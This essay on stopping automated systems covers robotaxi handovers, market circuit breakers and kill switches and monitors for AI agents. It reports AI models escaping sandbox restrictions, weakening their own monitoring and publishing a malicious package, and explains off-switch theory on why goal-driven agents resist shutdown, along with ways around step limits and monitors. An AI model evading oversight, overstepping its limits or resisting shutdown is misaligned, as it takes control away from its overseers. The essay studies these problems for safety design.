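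Hiring enough people for the worst hour would be expensive, because the company in the example would need five times its usual staff, nearly all of them idle on a normal day. But most of the questions have the same cause, so one person could confirm the power cut and send a single instruction to every car in the area. If each car then asked only once an hour, staff would receive about 17 requests a minute, which they could handle.

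As a similar remedy, Waymo began giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. It had introduced the confirmation requests early on as a precaution, and they had worked in smaller power cuts. With fewer requests, people have fewer chances to catch a car's mistakes, so the change is safe only if the cars handle dark intersections well by themselves.

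Mission Local (2025) reported that Waymo suspended its service across the city a little after 7 p.m. and that its cars were back on the roads on Sunday afternoon. City officials had urged residents to stay off the streets so that emergency crews could get through. Waymo told its cars to pull over and park, then brought them back to their depots in waves, since releasing them all at once could have created new jams.

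Koopman and the engineer Missy Cummings called for extra permit requirements once a robotaxi fleet passes a certain size, to ensure its operator can handle large-scale failures. Koopman warned in a news report carried by LexisNexis (2025) that an earthquake would have been a problem. Waymo had more than 2,500 cars in five areas at the time. A fleet-size rule makes sense because a precaution that is harmless in one car can block a city when hundreds of cars take it together, as with the market makers that all paused at once in 2010.

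Cruise's car should have waited for a person before moving, but many of Waymo's cars could probably have moved without waiting. Companies can avoid both mistakes by reserving staff for rare, dangerous cases. Collisions with pedestrians are rare enough that a car can always wait for approval after one without creating much of a queue, provided its request goes ahead of routine questions.

### What a handover should contain

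The person who answers a request may have only seconds to understand a situation they have not been following. They need to know what the system has tried, what is still uncertain, how much time remains and what will happen if nobody answers.

Suppose an AI agent is moving a company's customer records to a new database and gets stuck. A useful message would report that the agent has copied 60 percent of the records, that two attempts to copy the rest failed with a permission error, and that the agent hasn't confirmed whether the new database has today's changes. It would add that the old database is due to shut down at 6 p.m., and that without an answer by 5.30 p.m. the agent will use its existing permission to postpone the shutdown and leave the old database in use. A message with only "Migration failed, please advise" would leave the person reading it to investigate everything from the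 beginning.

After the Cruise crash, important information did not reach everyone who needed it. The car quickly sent remote staff a three-second video of the collision, which did not show the dragging. Some remote staff saw the car pulling over through their live connection, but Cruise's response team first classed the crash as minor and took two hours to upgrade it. At 3:45 the next morning, an engineer finally messaged colleagues across the company that the car had moved with the woman underneath. Koopman recommends that response plans specify each handover and the information it must include.

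A system also needs to compare how long it can safely wait with how long a reply is likely to take. If the queue is 40 minutes long and the old database shuts down in ten, the agent should postpone the shutdown immediately and then ask. Any action it takes without an answer should be one it already has permission for and that does little harm if it proves unnecessary. It shouldn't treat silence as approval for anything riskier.

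The right fallback can change as the wait gets longer. A robotaxi can sit at a dark intersection for a minute without causing much trouble, but not for 40 minutes. After the first minute or two, it should try to reach the kerb if it can confirm that nobody is in front of it or under it.

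## Stops imposed from outside: limits, circuit breakers and off switches

A system can move to a safe fallback only if something detects that it should stop. Its own stopping rule may fail to detect this, because the rule often relies on the same sensor, code or belief that keeps the system going. The original MCAS used one sensor to decide both when to start and when to stop. The ExploitGym agents that believed there was a second scorer used that belief to judge whether they had finished.

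An outside stop helps only if it doesn't share the controller's faults. Many furnaces have a limit switch that cuts off the burner when the furnace itself gets too hot. The switch has its own sensor and doesn't respond to room temperature, so it works even if the thermostat is stuck.

Suppose the thermostat and the limit switch each fail 1 in 100 times when they should stop the burner. If the failures are independent, both fail once in 10,000 times. If half of each device's failures come from a shared cause, such as a fault in a sensor they both use, both fail about once in 200 times, or 50 times as often. Adding a third device that used the same sensor would barely reduce that rate.

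### Designing an outside stop

Designers have to choose what the stop measures, who sets the limit, whether the stop slows activity or halts it, and how activity resumes. Several stops from earlier cases differ on these points.

| Outside stop | What it measures | What it does | How activity resumes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Furnace limit switch | The furnace's own temperature | Halts the burner | By itself after cooling, or when a technician resets it |
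| Retry budget | Retries as a share of new requests | Slows retries | By itself, as new requests arrive |
| Broker's capital limit under Rule 15c3-5 | The money that orders put at risk | Blocks further orders | When the broker allows it |
| Futures halt of 6 May 2010 | The price move that waiting orders would cause | Halts trading for five seconds | By itself, with an auction |

A limit should be based on a quantity that rises with the harm and that the controlled system can't easily distort. People who profit from keeping the system running shouldn't set the limit alone, since they have a reason to make it loose or leave it unenforced. Slowing a system preserves some useful work, but halting it is safer when a single further action could do lasting damage.

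Automatic restarts suit brief faults. A furnace whose limit switch resets itself will overheat repeatedly if whatever made it overheat hasn't been fixed. A manual reset makes someone look at the furnace before it restarts, but the house stays cold if nobody is home.

### Halts and price bands in the US stock market

A circuit breaker is an outside mechanism that halts activity when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit. The US stock market has a market-wide one that compares the S&P 500 with the previous day's close. NYSE's *Market-Wide Circuit Breakers FAQ* (2024) says it is meant to address falls severe enough to exhaust liquidity. TradeZero's *What is a Market-Wide Trading Halt?* lists the three levels of decline that trigger a halt.

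| Fall in the S&P 500 | Between 9:30 a.m. and 3:25 p.m. | After 3:25 p.m. |
|---|---|---|
| 7% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 13% | 15-minute halt | Trading continues |
| 20% | Markets close for the day | Markets close for the day |

Individual stocks have price bands, which block trades too far above or below a reference price. NYSE describes this reference as generally the average price over the previous five minutes. According to NYSE (2015), the band in 2015 for a large stock priced above $3 was 5 percent for most of the day and 10 percent near the open and close. If the best price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, the exchange pauses trading in the stock for five minutes.

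The band moves with the price, so it catches sudden falls but not steady ones. A stock that loses 1 percent a minute is always about 2.5 percent below its five-minute average, so it could fall 18 percent in 20 minutes without touching a 5 percent band. The market-wide breaker's reference price stays fixed all day, so it would catch a similar fall in the whole index.

On 9 March 2020, as COVID-19 spread, the S&P 500 fell 7 percent within minutes of the open, triggering the first market-wide halt since October 1997 (Texas Public Radio, 2020). Three more followed on 12, 16 and 18 March. A mechanism that can go unused for 22 years could easily fail when it is needed, so the exchanges require certain members to take part in a test every year. NYSE Regulation's *Testing Opportunity for Market-Wide Circuit Breaker Mechanism* (2026) announced one for April 2026.

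The single-stock pauses were tested most severely on 24 August 2015. Before the market opened, the most heavily traded fund that tracks the S&P 500 was down more than 5 percent, and the E-mini had fallen to its 5 percent limit, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that 1,278 pauses followed, 1,058 of them in 327 exchange-traded products, mostly funds that hold many stocks but trade like a single share. That is an average of more than three pauses per product, so one pause was often not enough.

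Protections against a sell-off also seem to have contributed, because they kept nearly half of the securities that the funds held from trading at the open on the New York Stock Exchange. Traders normally keep a fund's price close to the value of its holdings, which is hard when many of the holdings have no current price. The late openings can't be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks the Nasdaq 100 also swung wildly, although all Nasdaq-listed stocks had opened on time. And 80 percent of exchange-traded products had no pause. The exchanges have since changed their rules for the automated auctions that reopen a stock after a pause.

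### China's four-day circuit breaker

China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker on 4 January 2016. A 5 percent move in the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies, halted trading for 15 minutes, and a 7 percent move closed the market for the day. The index fell through both levels on the first day and again on 7 January, when trading ended less than half an hour after the open. Regulators suspended the breaker that evening.

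The two levels were only 2 points apart. If the market's random movements are typically 0.5 percent a minute and 100 minutes of trading remain after the first halt, the index has about a 69 percent chance of falling another 2 points and closing the market, even without panic. With the 6-point gap between the first two US levels, the chance would be about 23 percent.

*Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* finds that the halts failed to stabilise the market, delayed price adjustments and contributed to volatility and speculation. But the breaker was not the only cause of the falls. The Shanghai index rose about 2 percent the day after the breaker was suspended, then fell more than 5 percent on 11 January with no breaker in force.

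### Does a circuit breaker attract the price?

Investors who expect a halt may hurry to sell before it starts, which makes the halt more likely. Economists call this the magnet effect. Suppose an investor borrows $90 to buy $100 of shares that track the market. If trading stops when the market is down 7 percent and reopens when it is down 13 percent, the shares will be worth $87, less than the debt, so the investor has a strong reason to sell before the halt.

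*The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (Chen, Petukhov and colleagues, 2024) models this behaviour mathematically. Investors in the model disagree about the outlook for shares, so the optimists borrow to buy more of them. The optimists can normally reduce their debts by selling gradually as prices fall, but not during a halt, so they cut their borrowing when one becomes likely. The price then depends more on the pessimists, who think the shares are worth less.

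The researchers compared the same market with and without a breaker. Share prices were generally lower with one. As prices approached the trigger, volatility, trading and the chance of a halt all rose sharply. According to the abstract quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Are “circuit breakers” overrated?* (2023), a breaker does harm when it blocks trades that would have spread risk sensibly and good when it blocks irrational speculation, so it can leave investors better or worse off overall.

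Evidence from real markets is mixed. Chen and colleagues found support for their predictions in market data. *The magnet effect of circuit breakers and its interactions with price limits* (2020) studied stocks approaching their daily price ceilings. By one measure, the ceiling's pull was six times as strong when the market index was within 3 percent of its circuit-breaker threshold, but this result comes from a small group of stocks.

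The halts of March 2020 provide evidence both for and against a magnet effect. The MIT Golub Center for Finance and Policy observes that prices appeared to fall faster as they neared the 7 percent trigger. It also cites the New York Stock Exchange's finding that on three of the four days the market stayed near that level for most of the day after the halt. On 16 March it held there until about noon but closed 12 percent down. Rapid falls just before a halt are weak evidence of a magnet effect, because researchers who study only days with halts are selecting the days with the worst selling.

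The World Federation of Exchanges found that traders on those four days tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the halts, the opposite of what the magnet effect predicts, and that selling pressure eased afterwards. The federation represents the exchanges that run the breakers, so it has an interest in the result. Nobody can observe how the same days would have gone without halts.

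A halt triggered by volatility rather than by a price level might weaken the effect, as it does in the model in *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers*. Traders would have no fixed price to race towards, though they could still try to guess when volatility would reach the limit.

### Step limits, spending limits and monitors for AI agents

The simplest outside stop for an AI agent is a counter in the software that runs it, which ends the session when the agent reaches a set limit on steps, time or spending. The counter works without any judgement about what the agent is doing, so the agent can't get an exception by arguing for one.

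A step counter measures activity, not harm, so it can't prevent a single damaging step. An agent can also get around a step limit by splitting up the work. If an agent with a limit of 100 steps starts ten helpers with 100 steps each, together they have 1,100 steps, so all the helpers should share one budget. Time limits have a similar weakness. If the chance of forbidden behaviour is 1 percent in each hour, an eight-hour limit keeps the risk per session to about 8 percent. But six such sessions in a row are as risky as one 48-hour run, unless agents grow more reckless during a session, as they seem to have done in ExploitGym.

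A monitor tracks what the agent is doing. Before the incidents of summer 2026, Anthropic largely relied on the configuration of its test environments to contain its models. It watched some high-risk tests live but generally reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Now a classifier ends the task when a model tries to escape, and it also responds to unexpected internet access. It blocks the suspect action before it runs and alerts a person.

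Anthropic also asks outside testers to confirm that every task can be solved in principle, which removes a cause of runaways before they start. People can still miss flawed tasks, though. When Anthropic reviewed its training tasks, it found that people had sometimes wrongly dismissed automated warnings about flaws as false alarms.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a monitor with several stages. Simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token and pass anything suspicious to slower, more thorough AI investigators. These examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the run as a whole. The monitoring uses about 20 percent as much computing power as the activity it checks.

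OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after the monitor detects a concern. For a likely violation of a critical security boundary, the staff on call then have another 30 minutes to establish that the alarm is false. If they can't, they are expected to pause the activity. This rule makes sense when letting a real attack continue would do much more harm than an unnecessary pause. If it would do 100 times as much harm, staff should pause whenever the chance of a real attack is above about 1 percent.

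### A central halt

A rule requiring people to pause a run works only if they do it. In September 2026 an OpenAI research model found a gap in its sandbox's internet restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. According to Diario TI's *OpenAI ya puede cortar en 35 segundos cualquier experimento con sus modelos*, the monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. The run should have stopped automatically but didn't, and staff were unsure whether it was supposed to. NDTV's *OpenAI Builds A 'Kill Switch' To Stop Risky AI Model Work* reports that they shut it down by hand about two and a half hours later.

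In November OpenAI announced Control Room, a central system that can halt any model job on its research computers. Each job gets an identification number, and the software that runs the model checks that number with Control Room before producing more output. After a stop order, the software refuses further requests from that job. The order can take up to 35 seconds to take effect because the software briefly stores recent permissions to cope with the volume of requests.

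The check sits outside the code of the individual experiments. Raj (2026) explains in *Stopped in 35 secs* that many researchers write that code and change it often, while far fewer programs run the models. A bug in an experiment therefore can't disable the stop. OpenAI also searches continuously for models running without Control Room. In TechRadar's *'The models are really devious'*, Richard Ho, OpenAI's head of hardware, goes further and argues for kill switches built into the hardware, because safety software is designed on the assumption that the hardware beneath it is secure.

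If Control Room breaks down, the software rejects all requests until Control Room is working again. Engineers call this failing closed. It would be dangerous in an aircraft's controls, but research jobs can usually wait. It also means that sabotaging Control Room stops the models instead of letting them run without limits. The drawback is that a fault in one service can halt every job at once.

The 35 seconds cover only the last step, between the stop order and the halt. An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take 360 actions during the hour that alerts and human checks may take, and three or four more before the halt takes effect. Letting the monitor send the stop order itself, as OpenAI allows in serious cases, saves much more time than making the halt instant.

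Stopping a model also does not undo what it has done. A program it has started on someone else's computer can keep running, and the malicious package that Claude Mythos 5 published would have stayed available for others to install.

These systems also can't stop what they don't detect. OpenAI's earlier monitoring did not cover every run in which a model used tools. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) notes that research has shown a model's reasoning doesn't always reflect its real goals, so a monitor that reads this reasoning can miss a hidden aim. OpenAI warns that checking actions one at a time on long tasks is not enough to follow the intent behind all of them. When OpenAI replayed a small set of earlier cases with a newer monitor built for long-running models, the monitor caught considerably more misbehaviour, and staff judged what it missed to be minor.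 OpenAI already knew about those kinds of misbehaviour, so the test is weaker evidence of how well the monitor would catch new ones.

OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that two of its agents had weakened the monitoring meant to catch misbehaviour, and said it had no satisfying explanation, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*.

### Why a goal can make a stop look like an obstacle

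An agent may resist being switched off because it couldn't then achieve its goal, even if it has no survival instinct. The computer scientist Stuart Russell makes this point about a robot sent to fetch coffee. Suppose the robot values only fetching the coffee, which is worth 1, and there is a 10 percent chance that somebody will switch it off on the way. The expected value is 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 1 if it disables the switch.

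The argument applies only to an agent that can foresee the stop, knows how to prevent it and chooses actions by their expected results. A thermostat does none of this, and today's AI agents do it inconsistently. Designers can't rely on that inconsistency lasting, so researchers have looked for goals that would give a capable agent no reason to interfere with its off switch.

### The off-switch game

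*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes a robot that is designed to do whatever is best for a human but is uncertain what that is. The robot can carry out its plan at once and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the plan and let the human decide.

Suppose the robot thinks the plan has an 80 percent chance of being worth 10 to the human and a 20 percent chance of being worth −20. The human knows which is true and decides correctly.

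| Robot's choice | Plan is good (80%) | Plan is bad (20%) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 10 | −20 | 4 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Let the human decide | 10 | 0 | 8 |

Letting the human decide is best because the human blocks the plan only when it is bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove the general result that, if the human is rational, the robot never does worse by leaving the switch in place, and does strictly better if it is uncertain whether the plan is good or bad. The robot has to treat the human's choice as information about the plan. If it assumed the switch went off at random, waiting for the human would never beat the better of its other two choices, acting immediately or switching itself off.

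The main objection is that people make mistakes. If the human decides correctly with probability *r*, letting the human decide is worth:

8*r* − 4(1 − *r*) = 12*r* − 4

This is more than 4, the value of acting at once, only if *r* is above two-thirds. If the robot becomes 99 percent sure that the plan is good, the human has to be right more than 98 percent of the time. A robot that keeps learning what people want may therefore have less and less reason to defer to them. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) and *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) treat the problem with more formal game theory, and both note that a robot has less reason to defer if it is too certain and knows the human is irrational.

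Sometimes the robot would be right not to defer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, where the child shouldn't have an off switch. But a robot that was confident and mistaken about an adult's wishes would reason the same way. The result also depends on designers building a robot that aims at what the human wants. Bostrom's paperclip AI doesn't, so it would learn nothing relevant to its goal from a human's decision to press the switch.

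### Safely interruptible agents

In *Safely Interruptible Agents* (2016), Laurent Orseau and Stuart Armstrong studied agents that learn from repeated experience, which interruptions can distort. In their example, a robot can sort boxes in a warehouse or carry boxes in from outside. If the robot is outside when it rains, a person interrupts it and brings it in.

Suppose a robot earns 10 points for carrying in a box and 6 for sorting one inside, but rain interrupts half of its trips outside, and interrupted trips earn nothing. Going out then earns an average of 5, so the robot may learn to stay inside, even though its owner would rather have it bring in boxes whenever the weather is dry. A robot could likewise learn to keep away from the person with the off switch.

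Orseau and Armstrong wanted an agent to learn the behaviour that would be best if nobody ever interrupted it. They proved that one common learning method, Q-learning, can already do this, while another, Sarsa, needs a small change. The difference lies in how each method values a step:

Q-learning: value of a step = reward + value of the best next action

Sarsa: value of a step = reward + value of the next action actually taken

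When the person forces the robot back inside, Sarsa lowers its estimate of the trip's value. Q-learning bases its estimate on the best action the robot could have taken next, so it still values the trip at 10. The proof holds only if the robot is left uninterrupted often enough to learn what each action is worth.

The main objection is that the proof covers only what an agent learns from being stopped. An agent that learns to ignore interruptions might still break the switch if that helped with its task. The approach also discards evidence about what the owner wants, such as when somebody keeps stopping a robot because it is damaging the boxes. The robot in the off-switch game would use that evidence.

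### Thornley's shutdown problem

In *The Shutdown Problem* (2024), the philosopher Elliott Thornley describes the difficulty of designing a useful agent that shuts down when someone presses a shutdown button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the press, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves that agents meeting some innocent-looking conditions will often try to cause or prevent the press, even when they must sacrifice something to do so. The more patient the agent, the more it will sacrifice now to control whether the button is pressed later.

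Suppose an agent will have made three paperclips if someone shuts it down at noon and nine if it works until five. If it prefers nine, it has a reason to block the off switch. Designers could try to make it indifferent, for example by giving it a bonus worth six paperclips for a noon shutdown. But if a better machine then raises the five o'clock total to ten, the agent will prefer to keep working.

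Thornley's proposed remedy is an agent that prefers more paperclips only when comparing outcomes with the same shutdown time. It has no preference between shutting down at noon and shutting down at five o'clock. This differs from indifference because a small improvement to either option doesn't create a preference. Suppose the agent would have three paperclips at noon or nine at five, and blocking the shutdown button uses up one. Blocking would leave it with two at noon or eight at five, which is worse in either case, so it doesn't block the button.

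The main objection is that nobody knows how to reliably give a capable AI model such unusual preferences. Thornley and colleagues have trained simple agents in a small grid world to choose randomly between longer and shorter runs while still doing well within each. This shows the idea can work there, but an agent that runs for days with internet access is a much harder case. The preferences also give the agent no reason to keep the button working. If a new method makes more paperclips by noon and by five, but happens to cut the wire to the button, the agent has a reason to use the method and none to repair the wire.
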